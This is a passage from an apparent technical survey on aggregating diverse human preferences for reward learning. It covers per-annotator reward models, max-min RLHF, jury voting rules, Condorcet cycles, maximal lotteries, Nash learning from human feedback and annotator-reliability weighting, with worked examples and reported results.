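The average and the minimum use information that pairwise votes may not contain. Adding 5 to all of the third B supporter's scores would fit that person's votes equally well, but it would raise R's minimum from 2 to 7, and R would then win under the minimum rule. Such a shift doesn't change the winner under the average rule, but a change in a person's scale can. Halving all three B supporters' scores would leave their rankings the same, but R would then have a higher average than B, 4.8 to 3.8.

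A Bradley–Terry fit produces larger score gaps for people who vote more consistently, so averaging raw scores in effect weights annotators by reliability, even if nobody intended it. Borda avoids both problems because it uses only each person's order, but it also discards the information that R is intolerable to the third B supporter. Bakker and colleagues assume that scores are comparable between people. This is easier to defend in their case than for most preference data, because a single reward model scored everyone and its training data came from ratings on a common scale.

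### Learning a person's taste from a few votes

A separate reward model for each annotator needs far more votes than most annotators cast. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reduce this number by assuming that people's tastes are different mixtures of the same few ingredients. All annotators share $K$ basis reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$, and annotator $i$'s reward is

$$r^{(i)}(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,r_k(x,y),\qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_{ik}=1.$$

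Training fits the basis functions and everyone's weights together by minimising the logistic loss on each person's own votes. For a new person, the basis functions stay fixed and only the weights need fitting, which means fitting a single number when there are two basis functions.

In the experiments, each basis function is a weighted sum of 4,096 features from an existing reward model. A separate linear model for each person would have to learn 4,096 weights, sometimes from as few as four votes. Bose and colleagues compared their method with a single Bradley–Terry model for everyone, measuring how often each correctly predicted a person's choice on new pairs.

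| Data | Annotators | One model for everyone | Shared basis, personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse tastes | 2,000 simulated | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, similar tastes | 2,000 simulated | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 training votes each | 40 workers | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 training votes each | 40 workers | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM chatbot conversations | 1,286 people | 62.5% | 71.0% |

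The simulated results are the least informative, because the simulation built each person's taste as a weighted mixture of ten reward models, which is the form the method assumes. On the Reddit data, the method's advantage fell by half when the workers in the training set supplied 150 votes instead of 100, so part of the advantage may come from using scarce data better. The PRISM result is the most impressive, because accuracy rose from 61% to 71% with fewer than four examples per person, for people whose votes were not used to train the basis functions.

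The personal models do not by themselves choose a response for the whole group. If a developer averages the personal rewards, the result is again a single reward function, whose weights are the average of the annotators' weights, as in the Moral Machine system. This function can differ from the pooled Bradley–Terry fit, but keeping the personal models separate changes the result only if the developer combines them with a rule other than averaging.

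### Clusters and the worst-off group

Another way to manage with few votes is to pool them within groups of similar people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) finds the groups with a form of expectation–maximisation. The method assigns each person to the group whose reward model best fits that person's votes, refits each group's reward model on its members' votes, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Like the shared basis, this requires knowing which votes came from the same person.

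The language model then trains on whichever group is currently worst off:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb E\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. At each step, the procedure finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise it.

Modeling each annotator separately is motivated by the fact that a pooled reward model serves a minority badly. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy on the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

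They next compared the trained language models with the base model on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. For one pair of groups, the max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's preferences and 60.0% by the second's. A single reward model trained on the ten-to-one mixture scored 55.1% and 45.1%. But the max-min model had learned from an even mixture, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model trained on an even mixture, which scored 56.0% and 52.0%. The max-min model also did better for both groups in the other two pairs, by between 0.8 and 2.9 percentage points, but differences that small are weak evidence with only 50 prompts.

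In a smaller test, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. Max-min training produced reviews that were both. This is an easy case because the two preferences are compatible and neither group cared about what the other wanted, whereas R and B supporters can't both get their first choice.

The max-min objective also ignores the size of the groups, so a group with 1% of the annotators can determine the result. And it doesn't protect individuals within a group. If the three B supporters in the earlier table form one group, and its score is their average, R scores 8 with one group and 5.3 with the other. R's minimum is then higher than N's 5, so R wins, even though one person still gives it a 2. The groups' scores are also still hard to compare, because each group's reward model can have a different zero point.

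### A jury of reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* combines personal reward models built on a shared basis with an explicit vote. A language model proposes several answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one to show the user. When society's values change, developers recruit new annotators and learn only their weights, which takes much less work than retraining the whole system. Unlike in the method of Bose and colleagues, weights can be negative, so one model in the jury can penalize what another rewards.

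The paper's preferred rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes and passes them to each juror's next choice. Adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the outcome under this rule, unlike under Borda.

The experiment used simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Its basis was six moral concerns from a psychology questionnaire (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) rather than a learned one. Each annotator answered 20 comparisons, and juries of 30 then ranked ten answers to each of three questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft.

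When all jurors came from a single century, plurality, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With ten jurors from each century, this was true for only one question of three. On women's rights, plurality and instant runoff usually chose an answer that rejected equal rights on religious grounds, while Borda and Copeland usually chose one that would give women the vote in orderly steps. The result also depended on who was on the jury, since these two answers won in only 55% to 67% of 200 randomly drawn juries.

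These results illustrate how much the rule can matter, but they provide little evidence about real people, because the paper sets the moral weights for each century by hand. It acknowledges that the winners in the more uniform groups largely follow from those weights. It also suggests that a jury would be harder for a language model to exploit than a single reward model. That may be true of flaws in one juror's weights, but a flaw in a basis function affects every juror who gives that function much weight.

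### Missing identities, wrong predictions and changing people

Every method that learns from a person's votes needs a record of who cast each vote, which pooled datasets often lack. Keeping such a record creates a privacy risk, because the weights learned from it are a profile of the person's values. Methods that use written opinions don't need a voting history, but the opinions reveal at least as much about the person.

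The election also counts predicted votes, some of which are wrong. In the jury experiment, the estimated rewards put 86% to 91% of pairs in the same order as the true rewards. A ballot with ten answers contains 45 pairs, so a typical ballot had about four to six in the wrong order. In a small group, these errors can change the result. Suppose the five annotators are split 3–2 in favour of B over R, and each predicted vote is independently right 90% of the time. The predicted majority is then wrong about 22% of the time, rising to about 42% if each predicted vote is right 70% of the time.

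Larger juries reduce this problem if the errors are independent. If thousands of voters are split 60–40 and each vote is predicted with 70% accuracy, the predicted split is about 54–46, which understates the majority but still gets the winner right. More jurors don't help when the errors are shared, for example because no basis function captures something that a minority cares about.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* bounds how far a jury's preferences can be from the population's. Suppose developers recruit new jurors in regular rounds and keep those from the last $\omega$ rounds. If the population's preferences shift by at most $\delta$ per round, then

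$$\text{distance}\;\le\;\text{estimation error}+\text{sampling error}+\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}.$$

The first term is the average error in the jurors' fitted weights, the second comes from having a limited number of jurors, and the third from keeping jurors who reflect older values. A longer window adds jurors but keeps more of those who reflect older values. Sampling error can also shrink slowly as the jury grows. With six basis functions, the general rate the paper cites implies that halving this error could take about 32 times as many jurors. Even a small distance doesn't guarantee the right winner, because a slight change in the jury can reverse a close vote.

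The bound covers only changes that the fixed basis functions can express. If people start to care about something new, refitting the weights won't capture it, and developers have to learn the basis again. Clusters can also be unstable. In the test by Chakraborty and colleagues, the method sorted every simulated person correctly after the fourth iteration, but the team had built two distinct groups and set the number of clusters to two. Real people's preferences also change with context, which a method can't represent if it gives each person one permanent group or one fixed set of weights.

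## Majorities that run in a circle, and choosing by lottery

When a jury's majorities form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single ranking agrees with all of them. Some researchers conclude that developers should stop training on scores. Whether they are right depends on how a reward model handles a cycle and how often people's preferences form one.

### One score and three equal majorities

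Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a three-response cycle to show the problem. Two thirds of the annotators prefer R to B, two thirds prefer B to G, and two thirds prefer G to R. To match a two-thirds majority exactly, a Bradley–Terry model needs a reward gap of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The votes therefore require

$$(r_R-r_B)+(r_B-r_G)+(r_G-r_R)=3\ln 2\approx 2.08.$$

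But each reward appears on the left side once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side is always zero and no reward function can match all three majorities.

A single reward model fits these votes best by giving all three responses the same reward. Each response has an average vote share of 50%, and the standard fit ranks responses by that average. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, just as it would for three responses that nobody could tell apart. Majority labels lead to the same tie, since each response wins one of its two comparisons and loses the other.

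With equal rewards, the next stage of training should not change the language model's behaviour. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that real training is noisy, so one response will probably end up with a slightly higher reward by chance. The language model then learns to favour that response, although the votes don't support this preference.

Three reward functions with rotated orders match the votes exactly.

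| Order of the reward function | Weight | R over B | B over G | G over R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, B, G | 1/3 | yes | yes | no |
| G, R, B | 1/3 | yes | no | yes |
| B, G, R | 1/3 | no | yes | yes |
| Ensemble's share | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

No other ensemble would work. The vote shares add up to 200%, the most that any mixture of rankings allows, so every function in the ensemble has to agree with two of the three preferences. An ensemble can represent the annotators' disagreement even when their majorities form a cycle, but the cycle becomes a problem when a developer needs a single order or winner.

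### What the representation hides

A reward model derives each reward from a representation $\phi(x,y)$, a list of numbers, so two responses with the same representation always get the same reward. Dong and colleagues study how this affects the fit. Their measure is the excess loss, the difference between the reward model's loss and the loss $\mathcal L^*$ of a predictor that knows every vote share. They prove that it splits exactly into two terms:

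$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^*=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

Here $p$ is the vote share for a pair, $\Delta r$ is the reward gap, and $\tilde p_\phi$ is the average vote share over all pairs that look the same under $\phi$. The embedding loss measures what the representation discards by treating different responses as identical. The agreement cost measures how far the remaining vote shares are from any that a single score can produce.

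Suppose the representation records only one feature, which R and G have and B lacks. R beats B by two to one and G loses to B by two to one, so on average responses with the feature tie with B, and the cycle can't be detected. If the representation also records a feature that separates R from G, the cycle can be detected, but no score can fit it. The table compares this with the earlier example of five annotators, where two rank R over G over B and three rank B over R over G. The figures are averages over the three pairs, for the best possible rewards.

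| Votes | Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | R and G look identical | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Cycle | All three differ | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Five annotators | R and G look identical | 0.231 | 0 | 0.231 |
| Five annotators | All three differ | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

In both examples, the richer representation removes the embedding loss but creates an agreement cost. For the five annotators, the total falls by half because the model can now learn that everyone prefers R to G. B got the higher reward when R and G looked identical, in line with the 3–2 majority, but R comes first now that the model can tell them apart.

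The five annotators' majorities contain no cycle, yet their agreement cost is about twice that of the cyclic example. A high agreement cost therefore shows only that the vote shares don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and is poor evidence that a dataset contains cycles.

Dong and colleagues also give a lower bound on the excess loss that grows with the probability that three random responses form a cycle. The bound applies only to rewards that never predict a more lopsided split than the real one. The standard fit for the five annotators violates this condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild, because it predicts that B is preferred to G 78% of the time when the real share is 60%.

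They tested the decomposition on three sets of human preferences: ratings of jokes from the Jester dataset, rankings of sushi, and people's choices between chatbot answers in MT-Bench. They took the representations from a pretrained sentence encoder and varied the number of dimensions. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose with more dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number, which they take as a sign that a representation can be too rich.

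Cycles alone can't explain that last result. A model with a richer representation can always ignore the extra detail and give the same rewards as before, so its best possible total can't be higher. A rise in the measured total must have another cause, such as gradient descent that stops short of the best fit, or groupings that change with the dimension instead of only getting finer. The team also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They kept the language model fixed while varying the representation, so there was no reason to expect its total to be at the minimum.

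DPO doesn't solve the problem of cycles. It treats the change in a response's log-probability as an implicit reward, and the differences between these rewards must also sum to zero around a cycle.

### How often majorities form a cycle

The strongest theoretical claim comes from Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, for any fixed number of annotators from three upwards. Each annotator's ranking is an independent draw from a Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. The annotator fills the ranking from the top, and each remaining response takes the next place with a probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, then for $n$ responses

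$$\Pr(\text{at least one cycle})\ge 1-c_1e^{-c_2n},$$

where the constants depend on the bounds and the number of annotators.

For example, if three annotators with equal weights rank responses at random, their majority preferences on any given three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18, or 5.6%. A hundred responses contain 33 non-overlapping sets of three, and the annotators' orders on these sets are independent, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 85%. With 300 responses, it is over 99%.

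This is weaker evidence against reward models than it looks. A cycle among hundreds of responses may include only bad ones, and it doesn't interfere with choosing the best response if a response outside the cycle beats every response in it.

The model's assumptions matter even more. Under the Luce model, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. The population's vote shares therefore contain no cycle, and one reward function fits them perfectly. The theorem's cycles arise because a small panel's majorities can differ from the population's by chance. Unless the weights are equal, these cycles disappear as more annotators judge the same responses. A reward model trained on many people's pooled votes estimates the population's shares,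 so the theorem gives little evidence about whether it will be trained on a real cycle in practice.

Liu, Long and colleagues also simulated rankings of three responses, with every mix of the six possible rankings equally likely. About 6% of the mixes produced a cycle, though the rate may differ for real opinions, which are not random mixes.

Elections provide the best measurements of human preferences. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, analysed surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people rated up to nine parties or candidates. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and checked whether a cycle left the election without a Condorcet winner. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had such a cycle. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did, and that cycle disappeared when the researchers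 weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Four elections had a Condorcet winner but a cycle among the other parties or candidates.

Voters may agree more than annotators do about what they are comparing. If parties lie on a line from left to right and each voter prefers parties closer to their own position, majorities can't form a cycle. The same is true if responses differ only in length and each annotator prefers responses closer to their ideal length. But majorities can form a cycle when responses differ in length, tone and accuracy.

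Researchers have also counted cycles in the judgements of AI models, which many developers now use in place of annotators. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had language models compare four responses to each prompt, two at a time. The judgements contained a cycle for 5.0% of the prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Random choices would produce a cycle for 62.5% of prompts. The team attributes the cycles to random error and removes some judgements to break the cycles before computing rewards. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements generally became less consistent as the compared models got closer in quality, and that the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent throughout. However, these figures measure inconsistency within a single judge, and a Condorcet cycle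 can arise even when each person's own judgements are consistent.

Cycles are much easier to find when the "voters" are measures of quality. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, and used three at a time to decide which of two language models was better. It found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 exam subjects, though it had many chances to find one because it searched every set of three from six metrics and every set of three models. But fast models tend to be less accurate, and measures that conflict in this way are more likely to produce cycles than voters whose views fall along one political spectrum. A developer who combines judgments made under several written principles, such as helpfulness and brevity, therefore has more reason to check for cycles than one who pools the votes of a large crowd.

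### Predicting preferences without a score

A developer who wants to represent cycles can train a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer. Its predictions don't have to fit a single ranking. The drawback is that comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 predictions, while a reward model needs only 16 scores.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, reduce this cost by splitting each preference into a part that fits an order and a part that runs in a circle. Each response gets a reward $r$ and a vector $v$, and the predicted log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ are

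$$s(y,y')=r(y)-r(y')+v_y^{\top}W\,v_{y'}.$$

The matrix $W$ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the last term. In two dimensions, this term is proportional to the sine of the angle between the vectors. To represent the cycle, the model can give R, B and G equal rewards and place their vectors 120 degrees apart on a circle. With a factor of 0.8, each response then beats the next by $0.8\times\sin 120^\circ\approx0.69$, the required $\ln 2$. Sixteen responses again need only 16 passes through the language model.

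An earlier design used only vectors. In two dimensions, it can't represent a response that beats all three members of a cycle, because a response beats only those within the half-circle ahead of it, and three evenly spaced vectors don't fit into a half-circle. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, the design still can't represent a response that beats every member of some cycles. Adding a reward solves the problem, since a high enough reward outweighs the circular term.

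The practical gain was small. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the combined model built on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, improved on the baselines by 1.23%. It did particularly well on questions with tied answers, but ties are not cycles. If cycles were a large part of the preferences in this benchmark, the difference would probably be bigger.

### Maximal lotteries

Predicting a cycle doesn't tell a developer which response to give. Voting theorists have a rule for this situation, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn later developed. It chooses a probability distribution over the responses. Write the majority margin as

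$$M(y,y')=p(y,y')-p(y',y),$$

the vote share for $y$ minus the vote share for $y'$. A distribution $\pi$ is a maximal lottery if no other distribution beats it in expected margin:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[M(y,y')\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for every }\pi'.$$

A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each pick a response without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose response more annotators prefer wins points equal to the margin. At least one maximal lottery always exists, and linear programming finds one quickly when the list of responses is short.

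In the cycle, every margin is 1/3. Suppose the lottery picks the responses with probabilities $q_R$, $q_B$ and $q_G$. Its expected margin against an opponent who always picks R is $(q_G-q_B)/3$, because G beats R and B loses to R. This must not be negative, so $q_G\ge q_B$. The same condition gives $q_R\ge q_G$ against an opponent who always picks B, and $q_B\ge q_R$ against one who always picks G. All three inequalities hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each response gets probability 1/3.

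In the five-annotator example, B beats R and G by a margin of 0.2 each. Any lottery that sometimes draws R or G loses on average to one that always draws B, so the maximal lottery puts all its weight on B. It does so whether or not G is on the list. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this among its advantages over the standard fit, which switches from B to R when G is added. They also cite a theorem that maximal lotteries are the only rule of this kind to satisfy versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. No rule that outputs a single order can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions together.

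Majority labels would also have put B first, without a lottery. A maximal lottery picks a different winner from majority labels only when no response beats all the others.

Liu, Long and colleagues describe this approach as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, if there are no ties, the lottery mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Under their Luce model, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as responses are added, roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ with three annotators and $n^{-2/3}$ with five. But this result has the same limitation as their result on cycles, because with enough annotators the response with the highest weight is a Condorcet winner. Whenever a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always picks it, so the two R supporters among the five annotators would never see R, and a 51% majority could exclude the other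 49%.

Even in a cycle, the lottery's probabilities don't reflect how many people support each response. Suppose R beats B by 80–20, B beats G by 60–40 and G beats R by 60–40. Solving the same three conditions gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between its two rivals, so R gets 20%, B gets 20% and G gets 60%. Only one mixture of rankings produces these vote shares, and in it 40% of people rank R first, 40% G and 20% B. R's large win over B raises G's probability because G beats R. Weighting responses this way makes sense in a game against an opponent, but it is hard to defend as a fair division among annotators.

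### Nash learning from human feedback

No linear program can list every response a language model could write. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, applies the same idea to whole language models. The preference between two models is the chance that people prefer a response from one to a response from the other:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[p(y,y')\big].$$

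The goal of training is the model with the best result against its strongest opponent, $\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$. Both sides of this game face the same problem, so the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. According to *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the solution is the maximal lottery.

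Developers approach it through self-play:

1. The current model and an opponent, usually a copy or an earlier version of the model, each answer a prompt.
2. A preference model predicts which answer people would prefer.
3. Training makes the current model more likely to give answers that beat the opponent's.
4. The opponent is updated, and the process repeats.

As in standard RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Halpern and colleagues write the objective as

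$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})+\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

with a penalty for each side, and this game has a single equilibrium. They also report that the method has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility, up to small terms, when votes are anonymous.

The penalty can affect the outcome as much as the votes do. If the base model gives R, B and G equally often, the equilibrium for the five annotators is 64% B, 31% R and 5% G at $\beta=10$, and about 99% B at $\beta=50$. (Here $\beta$ multiplies probabilities instead of rewards, so these values aren't comparable with those for the standard fit.) The R supporters get R more often at $\beta=10$ only because the model stays closer to the base model. For the same reason, it sometimes gives G, which nobody ranks first.

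### What the lottery costs

The most obvious drawback of a lottery is randomness. As with picking at random from an ensemble, this suits a story better than a question about a drug dose. Also, whichever response the lottery draws from the cycle, two thirds of the annotators would have preferred a particular alternative. The same is true of any fixed choice, but a developer can at least explain a fixed choice and test it in advance.

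Training is also harder because the target in self-play moves with the opponent, whereas standard RLHF maximises a fixed reward. In the cycle, G is the best reply to a model that always answers R, B is the best reply to G, and R is the best reply to B, so a model that only learns to beat its latest version can cycle forever. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues designed their algorithm to converge despite this. Huang and colleagues start with the part of the preferences that fits a ranking and gradually add the circular part. On standard chatbot benchmarks, their models beat versions trained by ordinary self-play, but those benchmarks don't test whether a model handles divided opinions well.

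Near-copies cause less trouble for the lottery than for the standard fit, but they still cause some. Exact copies are harmless because they share the probability that the original had alone. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are. Suppose B beats R by 51–49, and someone adds a slightly better wording of R that beats R and also beats B by 51–49. All the probability moves from B to the new wording, although it does only two percentage points better against B than R did. If the original contest is closer, an even smaller difference is enough. The standard fit's rewards would change only slightly here, although strong optimisation could still turn that into a large change in behaviour.

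### How to measure whether cycles matter

Most preference datasets can't show how common cycles are, because a different person judges each pair, and these single votes can form a cycle even when the group's majorities don't. In the Community Alignment dataset, at least ten people judged some of the prompts, but even these give only a rough idea, because a panel of ten reverses a true 60–40 majority about 17% of the time and ties another 20% of the time.

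A better study would have several hundred people rank the same six or so responses to each prompt. With 400 people, the standard error of a vote share is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect most 55–45 majorities. The prompts should include factual questions, requests for creative writing and contested opinions, since cycles may be common for one type of prompt and absent for another. The researchers would need to check only sets of three responses, because Liu, Long and colleagues show that without ties, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. They would also need a baseline for chance, since people who ranked responses at random would still produce cycles in roughly 6% to 9% of these sets. Resampling the annotators, as Barbaro and Kurella did with voters, would show which cycles are stable.

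The most important quantities for training are the share of prompts without a Condorcet winner and the margin by which a fixed answer loses on them. To measure that margin, developers can find, for each prompt, the fixed response that does best against its strongest rival. In the three-response cycle, even that response loses 67–33, while the lottery never does worse than 50–50. Comparing the lottery directly with a fixed answer would miss this difference, because the lottery only ties with each response in the cycle. If the best fixed response rarely loses by more than a point or two on real prompts, developers gain little from a lottery and can avoid its drawbacks by training on majority labels.

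## Whether disagreement is error or a difference in values

Borda, Copeland and the maximal lottery all give every annotator's vote the same weight. That is a poor policy if there is a right answer and some annotators are better at finding it. If R and B are answers to a question about a drug dose, for example, some annotators may have looked up the dose while others guessed, and a developer would want the careful annotators' votes to count for more. If R and B are poems, no vote is more accurate than another, and giving less weight to people who disagree with the majority only makes the result reflect their taste less. Much of the dispute between pooling and its alternatives depends on which of these cases annotation resembles.

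### Estimating rewards and reliability together

Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, use a simple version of the error view. Every pair has a true order, and annotator $i$ reverses it with probability $f_i$. If errors are independent, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of the order it supports by $(1-f_i)/f_i$. On a logarithmic scale, the vote therefore has the weight

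$$w_i=\ln\frac{1-f_i}{f_i}.$$

An annotator who errs 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who errs 40% of the time gets 0.41, so one careful annotator should outweigh five careless ones. Someone who errs half the time gets a weight of zero. If the error rate is above 50%, the weight is negative, and a vote for R becomes evidence for B.

This version makes errors equally likely on easy and hard pairs. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, let the error rate depend on the reward gap. Each annotator perceives a response's reward plus random noise, and a reliability parameter $\gamma_i$ divides the noise. One choice of noise distribution gives the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model:

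$$P_i(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(\gamma_i\,[\,r(x,y)-r(x,y')\,]\big).$$

When an annotator's reliability $\gamma$ is 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and raising $\gamma$ has the same effect as widening the reward gap. An annotator with $\gamma=0$ answers at random, and one with $\gamma=-1$ picks the better response only 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1. Jin and colleagues call annotators with negative reliability adversarial, because their votes tend to reverse the true order. Using normally distributed noise instead gives the heterogeneous Thurstone model.

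Nobody knows the rewards or the reliabilities in advance, so the usual methods alternate between them. They hold the rewards fixed while updating the reliabilities, then do the reverse. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, limit reliability to the range from −1 to 1 and update it with a simple formula:

$$\gamma_i=\frac{\sum_k d_k}{2\sum_k \kappa_k d_k^2}.$$

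The sums run over annotator $i$'s votes, and $d_k$ is the current reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The factor $\kappa_k$ is $\tfrac14$ when $\gamma_i d_k$ is zero and shrinks slowly as $\gamma_i d_k$ moves away from zero. An annotator's reliability is positive if the responses they choose have, on balance, higher rewards than the ones they reject, and negative if the chosen responses have lower rewards. Solving a set of linear equations then gives the new rewards, and the process repeats until the estimates converge.

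The votes determine only the product of reliability and reward gap. Doubling every reward and halving every reliability changes no prediction, so Shejole and colleagues fix the average and the spread of the rewards. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability changes no prediction either. The votes alone therefore can't show which of two opposed groups is adversarial, and a method has to start from an assumption. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts every annotator at a reliability of 1, so the larger group usually determines the signs.

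### Tests on questions with known answers

Shejole and colleagues tested their method on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. Its estimated scores ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. For comparisons of how hard passages are to read, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%.

The gains are small partly because the face data already excluded workers who failed easy test questions. When the team added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers, the ordinary fit got much worse, while the reliability-weighted methods held up well. But in simulations with no adversarial workers and few votes, weighting did slightly worse than the ordinary fit because it has extra parameters to estimate from the same few votes.

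Xie and colleagues use a heterogeneous Thurstone model to rank items from people's comparisons, then adjust a computer model's scores as little as possible, in squared error, to follow that ranking. For example, if the computer model scores three items 3, 5 and 4, listed from lowest-ranked to highest, the adjusted scores are 3, 4.5 and 4.5.

The first test used a version of the same reading data, also with 624 workers. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an unrelated one. The ranking from people's votes scored 0.375 with reliability weights and 0.340 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The adjusted scores reached 0.410 and 0.373 respectively, and the computer model alone scored 0.399. Combining the sources cut the computer model's squared error from 29.0 to about 8.1, with or without reliability weights. In a second test, 300 people compared the numbers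 of dots in 30 images. The best combination scored 0.943, while people and the computer program each scored 0.922 alone.

They also prove that when annotators' reliabilities differ, estimating them gives more precise rewards in large samples than assuming they are equal. The proof assumes that everyone's votes reflect one set of true scores. This is reasonable for ages, reading levels and dots, and Xie and colleagues limit their method to judgements of this kind. They leave to future work cases where experts are polarised and more than one ranking may be needed.

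### How a consistent minority comes to look unreliable

Of the five annotators, three rank B over R over G and two rank R over G over B. To apply the reliability formula to them, we assume the current rewards follow the majority order, with 1 for B, 0 for R and −1 for G.

| Vote of an R supporter | Reward of the chosen response | Reward of the rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R over G | 0 | −1 | +1 |
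| R over B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| G over B | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The differences add up to −2, so the R supporters' reliability is negative. The first update gives −0.67, and repeating it with the rewards held fixed leads to −0.76. The B supporters' reliability reaches the maximum of 1. On this scale, 0 means random clicking and −1 means a perfect adversary, so the method rates the R supporters as mostly adversarial, although each of them always follows a consistent ranking.

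The simpler model with one error rate per annotator gives the same result. Its most likely true order is B, R, G, with an error rate of zero for the B supporters and two thirds for the R supporters.

In the next update of the rewards, the R supporters' votes for R over B raise B's reward relative to R's, because their reliability is negative. Their votes for R over G likewise count in favour of G, even though all five people prefer R to G. A developer can avoid this by not allowing negative reliabilities, but the best permitted value for the R supporters is then zero, so their votes no longer count.

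If two more R supporters joined the panel, they would outnumber the B supporters four to three. The most likely true order would then be R, G, B, and the B supporters would be the ones with an error rate of two thirds. A reliability estimate that depends on which group is larger measures agreement with the majority. By contrast, a personal reward model for each annotator could predict every vote in both groups.

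This argument does not apply to reliability weighting for dots or drug doses, which have correct answers. If two people out of five consistently get a dose wrong, their consistency is not a reason to use their answer.

### Why annotators differ

The best direct evidence on why annotators disagree comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on diverging preferences. They read pairs on which annotators had split and assigned each pair one or more causes for the disagreement.

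| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

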